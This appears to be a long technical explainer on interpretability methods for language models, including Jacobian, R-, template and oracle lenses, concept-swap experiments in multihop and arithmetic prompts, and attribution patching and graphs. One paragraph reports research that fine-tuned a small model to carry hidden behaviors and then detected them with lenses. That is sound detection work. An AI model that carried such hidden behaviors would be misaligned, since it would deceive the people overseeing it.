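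The three methods give more similar results in later layers. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between the Jacobian and logit lenses' vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. These are the layers where the Jacobian lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. From 62% on, the two lenses' readouts grow steadily more alike, and in the last few layers all three methods give the model's next token. The logit lens therefore captures much of the same content in the upper half of the network without any fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice.

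### Changing the recipe

The averaged Jacobian involves several choices that could have gone differently, and Gurnee and colleagues varied them one by one. The first concerns attention. A head's output is a sum of weights times values, and a small change to the stream can alter both:

change in output ≈ Σ (change in weight × value + weight × change in value)

The frozen-attention variant drops the first term, so it keeps the effect of what a head copies but ignores the effect on where the head attends. Other variants count only effects on the current position, or only effects on later ones. The team also replaced the mean over texts with the median, since a few texts with very large Jacobians can dominate a mean.

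Changing how the lens is computed had little effect on the results. Taking the mean and stopping one layer before the end recovered slightly more concepts, and freezing attention sometimes increased the effect of ablations. Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, or positions followed by punctuation, made no meaningful difference. The main findings also held for the present-only lens, which ignores later positions. Success on the six sets is therefore weak evidence that a concept is available to later positions, even though the standard lens includes those positions in its average.

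The Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with only 10 passages of text, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest further gains. Ten passages may be enough partly because, at 128 tokens each, they contain more than 80,000 pairs of positions, although those pairs are far from independent.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the first layers, the correct answer ranked below 9,000th place. Increasing the number of passages from 30 to 150 changed almost nothing, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the results. But finding the final answer is close to predicting the next token, where Anthropic also found the Jacobian lens weakest, so the comparison does not settle whether the lens recovers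 intermediate concepts in GPT-2. The results do suggest that the method will not necessarily improve every kind of readout or work equally well in very small models.

A change to the backward pass made a larger difference than any of Anthropic's variants. Blank and colleagues suspected that errors build up as gradients travel back through many layers, so they borrowed three rules from an older attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The first rule treats the size by which normalization divides a vector as a constant, and the second does the same for the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. The third splits credit evenly between two intermediate results that an MLP multiplies together. For a product uv, an ordinary gradient credits u and v with uv each, which adds up to twice the actual output; halving each credit makes the total correct. The result, which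 they call the R-lens, has the same form as the Jacobian lens and takes about as much compute to fit.

The R-lens recovered more intermediate concepts than the Jacobian lens on every open model tested except the smallest of each type. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. When one model was asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. In another case, "Italy" ranked first on the word "Verona" around layer 5 with the R-lens but below 1,000th with the Jacobian lens. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's vectors for the intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on 30 multihop questions more than removing those of the other two lenses.

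Gurnee and colleagues left open whether early layers hold no concepts that a lens could identify, or hold them in a form that the Jacobian lens cannot read. These results suggest that the lens misses at least some early concepts. That doesn't mean the early content is globally accessible, however. "Italy" on the word "Verona" could be a simple association stored with the name, and an effect on one multihop answer does not show that many tasks use it.

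Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey went further with the J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. It uses similar backward rules and also sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The J++-lens gets its weights from tasks with known intermediate concepts, and clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. It therefore loses an advantage of the original lens, which needs no labeled examples. Testing the J++-lens on intermediate concepts is also a less independent check of its quality.

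Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have hidden behaviors, then used the lenses to decode the directions along which training had changed the weights most. In 10 of 12 settings, words naming the behavior had a better median rank across layers with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. This advantage mostly disappeared when the team combined the layers into one list, because the Jacobian lens also promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens beat the logit lens on the combined list in all 12 settings. Both the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens gave mixed results on directions taken from differences in activations instead of weights. The team used one small model and one training run per behavior, but their results show that the Jacobian lens can promote unrelated tokens, a fault that a recall score would not reveal.

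### An average over future outputs

Yan and colleagues asked what the lens is an average of. Take the final-layer vectors at the current position and all later ones, and average them. Call the result y. In their account, the Jacobian lens approximates the best linear prediction of y from the current activation h, whose matrix is

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The link between this formula and an average of derivatives is Stein's lemma. For a Gaussian variable x with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a smooth function g,

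E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[(x − μ) g(x)]

The left side is an average slope, and the right side is the slope of a line fitted to the data. For example, if g(x) = x³ and x is a standard Gaussian, the left side is E[3x²] = 3 and the right side is E[x⁴] = 3. On this account, the model's future final-layer states point, on average, toward the words at the top of the list. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, which limits how literally one can take this account.

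The average also obscures large differences between positions, since a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Yan and colleagues use the term "short horizons" for the strong links between a position and itself or its neighbors. They associate the few widely connected positions with sparse concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the total squared size fell from the early layers toward the output, while the strongest pairs' share of it grew.

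If most pairs contribute mainly noise, leaving them out should sharpen the readout. The team fitted each version of the lens on the same 200 texts and tested it on the six kinds of prompt. Their "recall rate" is actually a count of the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept reached the top 10.

| Prompt set | All pairs | Strongest 20% | Same position only | Different positions only |
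|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 4.70 | 6.36 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Multihop | 16.58 | 16.35 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 48.40 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 17.36 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 21.13 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Typo | 14.40 | 19.03 | 16.11 | 10.78 |
| Average | 18.71 | 22.14 | 17.07 | 15.02 |

Using the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count by 18%. Using the strongest 10% did almost as well, with an average of 22.00, but keeping only the strongest 1% reduced the average to 16.45. The count did not rise on multihop prompts. A higher count can also mean that the lens found the same concept in more places, without finding any it had missed, so these figures are not comparable to pass@k.

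Yan and colleagues did not find the clean separation they had hoped for, in which same-position effects predict the next token and the others carry concepts. Dropping the same-position effects weakened next-token prediction, but it also lowered the count of concepts on every set except multihop, where it made no real difference. Same-position effects alone came within 9% of the full lens's average. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that a present-only lens works about as well as the full one, and suggests that much of the information the lens recovers is at the position where the model is using it.

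Ostrow and colleagues propose sorting effects by how they vary with distance. The ordinary lens adds up the effects on later positions with equal weight, so an effect whose sign alternates from token to token cancels out. Their ω-J-lenses multiply the effect at distance τ by e^(−iωτ), which brings out effects that oscillate at a chosen frequency ω. Setting ω = 0 restores the equal weighting. So far, Ostrow and colleagues have demonstrated this selectivity only on a small artificial task.

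### Concepts longer than one token

Every lens described so far can only rank single tokens. When a prompt leads Claude to think of photosynthesis without naming it, the best the Jacobian lens can do is "phot". The obvious remedy, computing a Jacobian for the whole word, runs into a problem, because the probability of a word with several tokens is a product:

P(photosynthesis) = P(phot) × P(rest of the word, given phot)

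The second factor exists only after the model has produced "phot" and run again, so no single score at the current position represents the whole word. Combining the vectors of a word's tokens doesn't work well either. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging the tokens' scores did not help, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that adding the vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same result.

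Anthropic's first solution, the template lens, starts from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. If μ_w is this average for word w, μ the average over all words, and Σ the covariance of the activations, the word's vector is

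t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, called whitening, discounts directions that vary a lot in any case. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, a difference of (2, 1) becomes about (0.02, 1).

Stein's lemma explains why this might resemble a J-lens vector. Let g(x) be the probability that the next word is w, given the activation x. Averaging (x − μ) g(x) amounts to averaging x − μ over the cases where w comes next, multiplied by how often that happens. The lemma then gives

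E[∇g(x)] = P(w) Σ⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The left side is the average gradient toward outputting w, much like a J-lens vector, and the right side points in the same direction as the template. Researchers can therefore use the template to approximate the gradient for a long word without computing it, as long as activations are roughly Gaussian and the next word depends mainly on x.

In a test on 126 multihop prompts, the Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but got sharply worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same trend. For example, when asked for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", but swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not. On single-token concepts the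 two methods were about even.

The template lens has several faults. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This is expected because a template records what tends to accompany a word that is about to appear, whether or not the model uses it. In the final layer, where a readout should match the output, the next word was among the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also rank high on many texts they have nothing to do with, and the researchers removed these from the vocabulary. Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

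Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens can return phrases outside the fixed vocabulary. When a prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black" ranks eighth in the Jacobian lens's readout of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers give the model the prompt and this first token, and the model completes the phrase in several ways, including "black hole". They get a vector for each candidate by prompting the model to remember the phrase and recording its activations while it processes an unrelated sentence about Paris. They then rank the candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

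This method was tested on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts with an unspoken concept of several tokens. The concept reached the top 10 in 36.6% of cases when the first-token clues came from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When it was added by hand, it reached the top 10 in 80% to 99% of cases. Given the prompt and the correct first token, a model produced the exact concept 89.9% of the time, so a plausible candidate is not evidence that the concept was in the activation. The evidence has to come from the match between the vectors and from swaps of these vectors, which did push answers in the predicted direction.

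Anthropic's oracle lens produces free-form phrases and needs the most preparation because it requires training two additional models. The first, the reconstructor, learns from template vectors to turn any phrase into a vector. The researchers then freeze it and train the second, the oracle, by reinforcement learning. Given an activation, the oracle generates a set of phrases and is rewarded based on how well a nonnegative sum of their vectors rebuilds the activation. On held-out text from Claude Haiku 4.5's own replies, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance of the whitened activations. Whitening puts all directions on the same scale, so this figure is not comparable to the J-space component's share of at most 10% of the ordinary variance.

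A reward for reconstruction could encourage phrases that fit an activation numerically but describe it badly. Gurnee and colleagues expect this to happen less than in methods that train both models together, because a frozen reconstructor cannot adapt to misleading phrases. Their hand-picked examples are encouraging. In one, Haiku read a Python function that deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. At the indentation before the function's last line, the oracle's phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". Python's error message in such cases does mention that the dictionary changed, but the error is a RuntimeError, so the oracle identified the problem but misnamed the error. When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only "return d".

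## Replacing an unspoken concept in two-step reasoning

An unspoken concept in a readout could be a step in the model's computation or a by-product of it. If it is a step, replacing it while the model runs should change the answer to the one the new concept implies.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal and then recalling how many legs it has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers applied a coordinate swap at every token position. The swap exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" J-lens vectors in each activation and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed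 to "6".

The "ant" vector is defined as the direction that most promotes the word "ant", so an edit that did only this would have produced an animal's name. The model instead answered 6. The researchers changed nothing obviously connected to legs or numbers, so later layers seem to have applied the same second step to a different animal.

The team made similar edits in tasks other than factual recall, including planning a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout already contains "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" makes the line end in "morning light". The edit promotes "light" directly, so the change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the new final word, because the model chose "morning" before it reached the rhyme. A single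 couplet can't rule out that the "light" vector also promotes words that often come before "light".

Another example uses a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small". The readout contains the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". They edited only English vectors, so the model must have done further computation to produce a Chinese word.

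The last example is a choice between A and B. The prompt lists past choices, ending with A, and tells the model that the latest outcome made it either happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then reply with one letter. Both versions of the prompt name both strategies, but the readout at the end contains words like "repeat" in the happy version and words like "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" directions changed answers of A to B and answers of B to A. The "switch" vector is unlikely to have already contained the answer, because it is averaged over ordinary text, and switching means choosing B only because the last choice in this prompt was A.

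To measure how often such edits work, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-step factual prompts with known intermediate concepts. They drew each replacement at random from the same category as the original, and counted a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 27 of the 50 prompts (54%) in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 35 (70%) in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The sample is too small to be sure that Haiku differs from the larger models. But an edit that merely disrupted the computation would rarely produce the specific answer implied by the replacement, and these edits did so on more than half the prompts in every model.

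Before the Jacobian lens existed, Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to decode the unspoken entity in two-step questions and redirected answers by editing along the decoded directions.

### Could the vectors contain the answer?

J-lens vectors are, on average, the directions with the most effect on the model's choice of words. One can therefore object that the swap experiments are circular, because researchers picked directions that affect outputs, edited them, and found that the outputs changed. On this view, the outputs would have changed no matter which representations the model was using to reason.

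Put so simply, the objection explains too little, since it predicts "ant" and not "6". A more careful version is that the vectors smuggle in the answer. Spiders and the number eight go together, so the "spider" vector may partly overlap with the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector with the one for "6". Suppose that

spider = s + 0.3e

ant = a + 0.3x

where e is the direction for "8", x is the direction for "6", and all four directions on the right are at right angles. An activation with 5 units of the spider vector is 5s + 1.5e. Swapping "spider" for "ant" turns it into 5a + 1.5x. A model whose later layers read only e and x would now answer "6" without having used the animal at all.

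This explanation can be tested. If the numbers carried along in the swap caused its effect, exchanging "8" and "6" directly should be just as effective. In the example, this direct exchange would give 5s + 1.5x, which contains exactly as much "6" as before. Both kinds of swap should therefore begin to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Typically, then, there are layers where replacing "spider" redirects the answer but replacing "8" does not, as one would expect if the model had identified the animal but not yet worked out the number. Before the model computes "8", an activation should contain little of either number, so a swap would have almost nothing to exchange. The comparison covers only prompts on which the swaps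 succeeded, so it does not explain the other 30%.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a related explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might not identify France first and look up its capital second. It might instead detect a general "Frenchness" and a request for a capital at the same time, and add them up:

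Paris ≈ Frenchness + capital city

France ≈ Frenchness + country

Swapping France for China would then replace Frenchness with its Chinese counterpart and turn Paris into Beijing in one step. Swapping Paris for Beijing would also replace Frenchness, so the two edits should again be about equally effective.

Nanda thinks the timing result makes this explanation unlikely for Claude. He also independently replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, but the evidence on this point was mixed there. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the model may have reached those answers in one step. He finds the choice between A and B especially convincing, because he sees no good reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" at the prompt's final full stop unless it later uses that information.

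### Splitting an independently built probe

The timing test uses J-lens vectors for both edits, so it cannot show whether those vectors matter more than other representations of the same concept. An activation that implies China may contain much information about China outside the J-space, and the model might reason with that instead. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens.

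For China, for example, they took prompts with different clues implying the country and different questions about it. They averaged the model's activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. The resulting direction is a simple probe that captures how activations typically differ when a prompt implies China. Because the questions vary, no single answer should dominate the probe. It can include information that has no effect on the model's outputs, since the method doesn't use those outputs.

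The team then used sparse decomposition to split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component, a nonnegative sum of 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. On 90 two-step prompts, they swapped one concept for another using the single-word J-lens vectors, only the J-space components, or only the remainders.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to the one implied by the new concept |
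|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space components of the two probes | 61% |
| Remainders of the two probes | 28% |
| Remainders, with the original J-space component clamped | 6% |

If the original concept is China and the new one is France, swapping only the J-space components gives an activation with France's J-space component and China's remainder. In most such swaps, the model's answer matched the new concept, even though the J-space component is much smaller than the remainder. Swapping only the remainders gives an activation with China's J-space component and France's remainder, and the answer matched the new concept in only about a quarter of these cases. A part's influence on the answer therefore does not simply increase with its size.

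Even the 28% appears to depend largely on the J-space, because later layers may use France's remainder to rebuild "France" there. To prevent this, the team clamped the original concept's J-lens coordinates for its name and for the tokens in its J-space component. With these coordinates clamped, exchanging the remainders changed only 6% of the answers, about 5 of 90.

However, besides blocking a route, the clamp holds "China" at its usual strength through all the later layers, so they keep receiving the original concept. The 6% result therefore shows that the remainder rarely determines the answer when it conflicts with an intact J-space component. In an ordinary run the two parts agree, and the remainder could still contribute to the answer.

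These results weaken the circularity objection considerably. The probes come from the model's own activations, so their J-space components are not outside directions that researchers inserted for their strong effects. Some circularity remains because each probe is split by its fit to J-lens vectors, which represent average effects on outputs, so one would expect the better-fitting part to have more influence for its size. But the average effect of the "France" vector is to promote the word "France", while these swaps counted as successes only if the model correctly answered a particular question about France, which the method's definition does not guarantee.

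A sum of 25 vectors could also include the vectors of words related to the concept, possibly even the answer to one of the questions. These extra vectors do not seem to explain much of the effect, since swapping the vectors of just the two words worked almost exactly as often.

### Failed swaps and the model's usual route

Three in ten swaps failed in the two larger models, and nearly half failed in Haiku. Some edits may have missed the concept, because a coordinate swap can move only the part of a concept that lies along the source word's vector. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated where the source concept had been weak in the lens from the start. They suspect that the model's representation of a concept often doesn't match any single token's vector. It can also be unclear which concept a token stands for. Barez and colleagues point out that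 "photo" in a readout could refer to photoperiodism or to various other words, and editing its vector would affect them all.

Noise in the J-lens vectors is another possible cause. Nanda expects it to do more harm in interventions than in readouts. A reader can ignore a few stray words in a list, but an edit along an inaccurate vector removes only part of the concept and adds the vector's error to the activation. Strengthening the edit to remove more of the concept also increases the error.

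A swap may also fail because the model did not use the intermediate concept. If its training data often described web-spinning animals as having eight legs, the model could go directly from the clue to the number. Replacing "spider" would then correctly leave the answer unchanged.

The success rates therefore don't measure how often the models reason through an intermediate concept in the J-space. The true share could be higher than 70% if many failures come from inaccurate vectors. It could also be lower, because a swap can succeed on a prompt where the model normally takes a shortcut. Suppose the model links the clue directly to "8" but also represents "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" could activate a pathway from animals to leg counts that would otherwise have had little effect on the answer. A successful swap shows that later layers can use the new concept to produce an answer,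 but not that they used the old concept to produce the original answer.

Removing concepts tests more directly whether the model relies on them. Gurnee and colleagues ran an ablation on the 50 prompts, which the intact model answers almost perfectly. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers. They spared vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

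In the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy fell to near zero, so Sonnet 4.5 normally depends on something in the J-space to answer two-step questions. But the ten vectors removed at a position may include "legs", which the prompt asks about, as well as "spider", the unspoken concept. The drop in accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two a particular answer depended on.

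## Tracing one arithmetic problem with per-prompt attribution

An arithmetic problem can have several unstated intermediate results, each depending on the one before, whereas the question about the web-spinning animal has only one. The usual way to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 is to get 21, then 42, then 49. If a model takes this route, the Jacobian lens should show the three numbers in that order, and changing one of them should affect the answer only in layers where the model has computed that number but not yet used it.

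### Three numbers in order

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines how Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". It tracks how the lens ranks the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, at the final token. None of the three appears in roughly the first third of the network. They then rise together until about 71% of the way through, when they separate and 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place about eight percentage points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

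The team checked this timing with a patch that doesn't use J-lens vectors. To replace 21 with another value v, they averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which the first sum is v, did the same for prompts in which it is 21, and added the difference at a single layer:

h_new = h + (mean activation when the sum is v − mean activation when the sum is 21)

Replacing 21 with v = 30 should change the answer to 67 if the model then doubles the sum and adds 7. Replacing 21 produced the expected answer at a depth of about 71% and had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at about 79%, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. A late change to 21 presumably fails because the model has already doubled it. The patching results therefore match the lens results on when each number matters, but neither method identifies what the model combines with 21 to get 42.

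### What one prompt's gradient adds

The J-lens vector for "21" is the direction that promotes the word "21" across ordinary text. In this prompt, 21 is a sum that must be doubled. The problem can be written as answer = s × m + d, with s = 21, m = 2 and d = 7. The gradient with respect to (s, m, d) is (2, 21, 1), so raising the sum by 1 raises the answer by 2. If the prompt multiplied by 5 instead, the same change would raise the answer by 5. An average over a thousand unrelated passages cannot capture this effect because it depends on the prompt's multiplier. A Jacobian computed on this prompt can capture it, but applies only to this prompt.

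Researchers use per-prompt gradients in several ways, which answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers about the arithmetic prompt |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Which words does this activation tend to bring about, in text generally? |
| Attribution patching | How much would the preference for 49 change if this activation came from a different problem? |
| Attribution graph | Which active concepts contributed to "42", and what did "42" contribute to? |
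| Exact linearization | How do the input vectors add up to this particular output? |

### Attribution patching

Patching replaces a component's activation a with its value a′ from another prompt. To estimate how this changes a score M without a separate run for each component, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, used the gradient ∇M(a):

true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

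The estimates can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For example, if M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which accounts for the difference.

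The reliability score is the size of that term divided by the size of the estimate. In this example it is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. The relevant curvature comes from the whole network after the patched component. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, the correction made the estimates worse. Computing the network's curvature in several small steps along the patch reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

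A few components may cause most of the error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of it, so measuring a handful of effects exactly can improve the other estimates. Accuracy can also vary between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and true effects in two models that control robots and reports no significant correlation between them in one model, π0.5 (r = 0.09).

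### Exact linear maps

One can also write a network's output on a single prompt as an exactly linear function of its inputs by holding the input-dependent factor in each nonlinear step constant, as the R-lens does. For example, many language models use the activation function x · σ(x), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying x by a constant 0.88 gives the same output.

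*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to entire models. Its "detached Jacobian", a Jacobian computed with the chosen factors held constant, reproduced the final vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one part in a million. *TensorLens* (2026) derives a linear operator for the whole transformer symbolically, using a high-order tensor that extends the attention matrix.

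The linearization is exact only for the output the model actually produced. If x rises from 2 to 3, the true output becomes 2.86. The frozen factor predicts 2.64, while the ordinary derivative predicts 2.85. The derivative predicts the change better, even though multiplying it by the original x gives 2.18 instead of the actual output, 1.76. An exact linearization can therefore divide up an output without accurately predicting the effect of an intervention.

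### Attribution graphs

Neither method gives the intermediate steps names. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did so by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and together imitate the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the sizes by which normalization divides. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the transcoder's errors:

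contribution of a feature = its activity × its weight on the target

A feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5. In an attribution graph, the features are nodes and these contributions are edges. Researchers then remove minor nodes and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". Error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them.

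In an 18-layer model, graphs from the largest transcoder traced 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt's tokens. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for explained inputs along the way, was 80%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for building such graphs, reports about 80% and 95% for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Like the frozen-attention version of the lens, these graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does. Their edges also describe the substitute network, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them by changing features in the original network. For pairs of features, a graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one. Predictions for larger changes were reasonably accurate one layer later but much less accurate after several layers.

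Their graph for 36 + 59 shows Claude 3.5 Haiku using a different method from the one taught in school. One pathway works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5 while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 + 9 to get the last digit. Reversing those for "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, so the separation into pathways is only approximate.

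### A graph made of J-lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph without training a transcoder. They used sparse decomposition to express each activation as a few J-lens vectors plus a remainder. Each selected vector became a node, already labeled by its token, and the remainder at each layer and position became an unlabeled node. To find the edges, they backpropagated each node's coefficient to the previous layer, with attention and normalization frozen as in the transcoder graphs. The gradient passed through the model's own MLPs instead of a substitute.

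Per-prompt attribution on the same arithmetic prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5 finds nodes for 21, 42 and 49 at the final token, in the order of the calculation, and 49 feeds the output. The node for 42 receives input from 21 and from a node called "doubled". A "mult" node traces back to the multiplication sign, but the literal 2 has no named node and contributes only through the remainder at its position. The model seems to have merged "multiply" and "2" into a single operation before applying it.

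The researchers then made coordinate swaps at every token position over the upper half of the layers:

| Concept exchanged | Calculation this implies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 for another number | 42 + the new number | the implied answer becomes much likelier but does not rank first |
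| 4 or 17 for another number | a different first sum | essentially no effect |

Two of the swaps insert the vector for 63, and their answers differ in the way the remaining steps require. If the vector simply pushed the output toward some associated answer, both swaps should have the same effect. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gives 70, the same answer as replacing 42 with 63, which is 21 tripled. Later layers apparently treat "doubled" as an instruction to carry out on another value.

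The two additions are less visible. The node for 21 appears with its value already computed. It receives some input from a "seventeen" node and from the remainder at the token "17", but none from the 4. Since swapping either operand also had no effect, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The swaps alone don't establish this, because they started halfway through the network, by which point the model may already have added 4 and 17. In the last addition, 49 receives input from 42 and, strongly in late layers, from the remainder at the token "7". The team suggests that the model may have merged "+ 7" into one operation, as it did with doubling, but no single token means "add seven", so the lens has no label for it.

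### What an incomplete graph can claim

Most of the influence on the output in this graph flows through the unnamed remainder nodes, and the graph is markedly less complete than those built from transcoders. The published picture shows only a selection of the graph's clearest parts, which a reader could easily mistake for the whole calculation.

The named nodes still support specific claims, as long as swaps back up those claims. The swaps of 21, 42 and "doubled" show that later layers can use these concepts in the way the graph depicts, but the graph does not show that those layers use nothing else. Much of the computation that turns 21 into 42 could take place in the unnamed remainder.

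We can conclude little from a missing node. Neither the literal 2 nor the 7 has a node, but the multiplication depends on the 2, and swapping the 7's J-lens coordinates partly works. Some of the information about the 7 therefore lies along a J-lens vector that the decomposition did not select.

Edge thickness is also a poor guide to importance. The edge from "doubled" to 42 is fairly weak, but replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changes the answer. An edge estimates a small effect across one layer with attention frozen, whereas the swap makes a large change at many layers and positions and lets attention respond.

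The labels are approximate too, because the decomposition is not unique and the algorithm runs separately at each layer. The supernode for 21 includes "twent", 26 and 29. These may reflect a partly computed number, or they may just be the nearest vectors the algorithm could find.

### Attribution without a dictionary

Two methods from 2026 avoid the remainder problem by not dividing activations into named concepts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from a similarity between attention heads and MLPs. Both produce a weighted sum:

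output = Σ selection weight × value

In an attention head, the weights set how much the head takes from each position. In an MLP, the weights are the neurons' activations, and each neuron's value is the fixed vector it writes. Holding all these weights as they were on the prompt turns the model into one linear graph. The method, called UNPACK, starts with the target token's logit and passes credit backward. Each component first divides its credit among the values it selected, and then among the earlier components that produced those values or caused their selection.

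UNPACK gives a third of an attention head's credit to the information the head copied, a third to the query at the current position and a third to the key it matched at the source position. It therefore accounts for where the head attends, which the frozen-attention graphs omit. The equal split is set by convention rather than measured.

Inputs can receive very large credits when their contributions nearly cancel. Suppose 6 units of credit arrive at a component whose two inputs contributed 3 and −2. Dividing by the sum of the contributions, 1, would give the inputs 18 and −12. UNPACK keeps the divisor at or above 80% of the contributions' total absolute size. Here that minimum is 80% of 5, or 4, so the inputs get 4.5 and −3, which add up to 1.5 instead of 6. Without this safeguard, the method ranked input tokens no better than chance.

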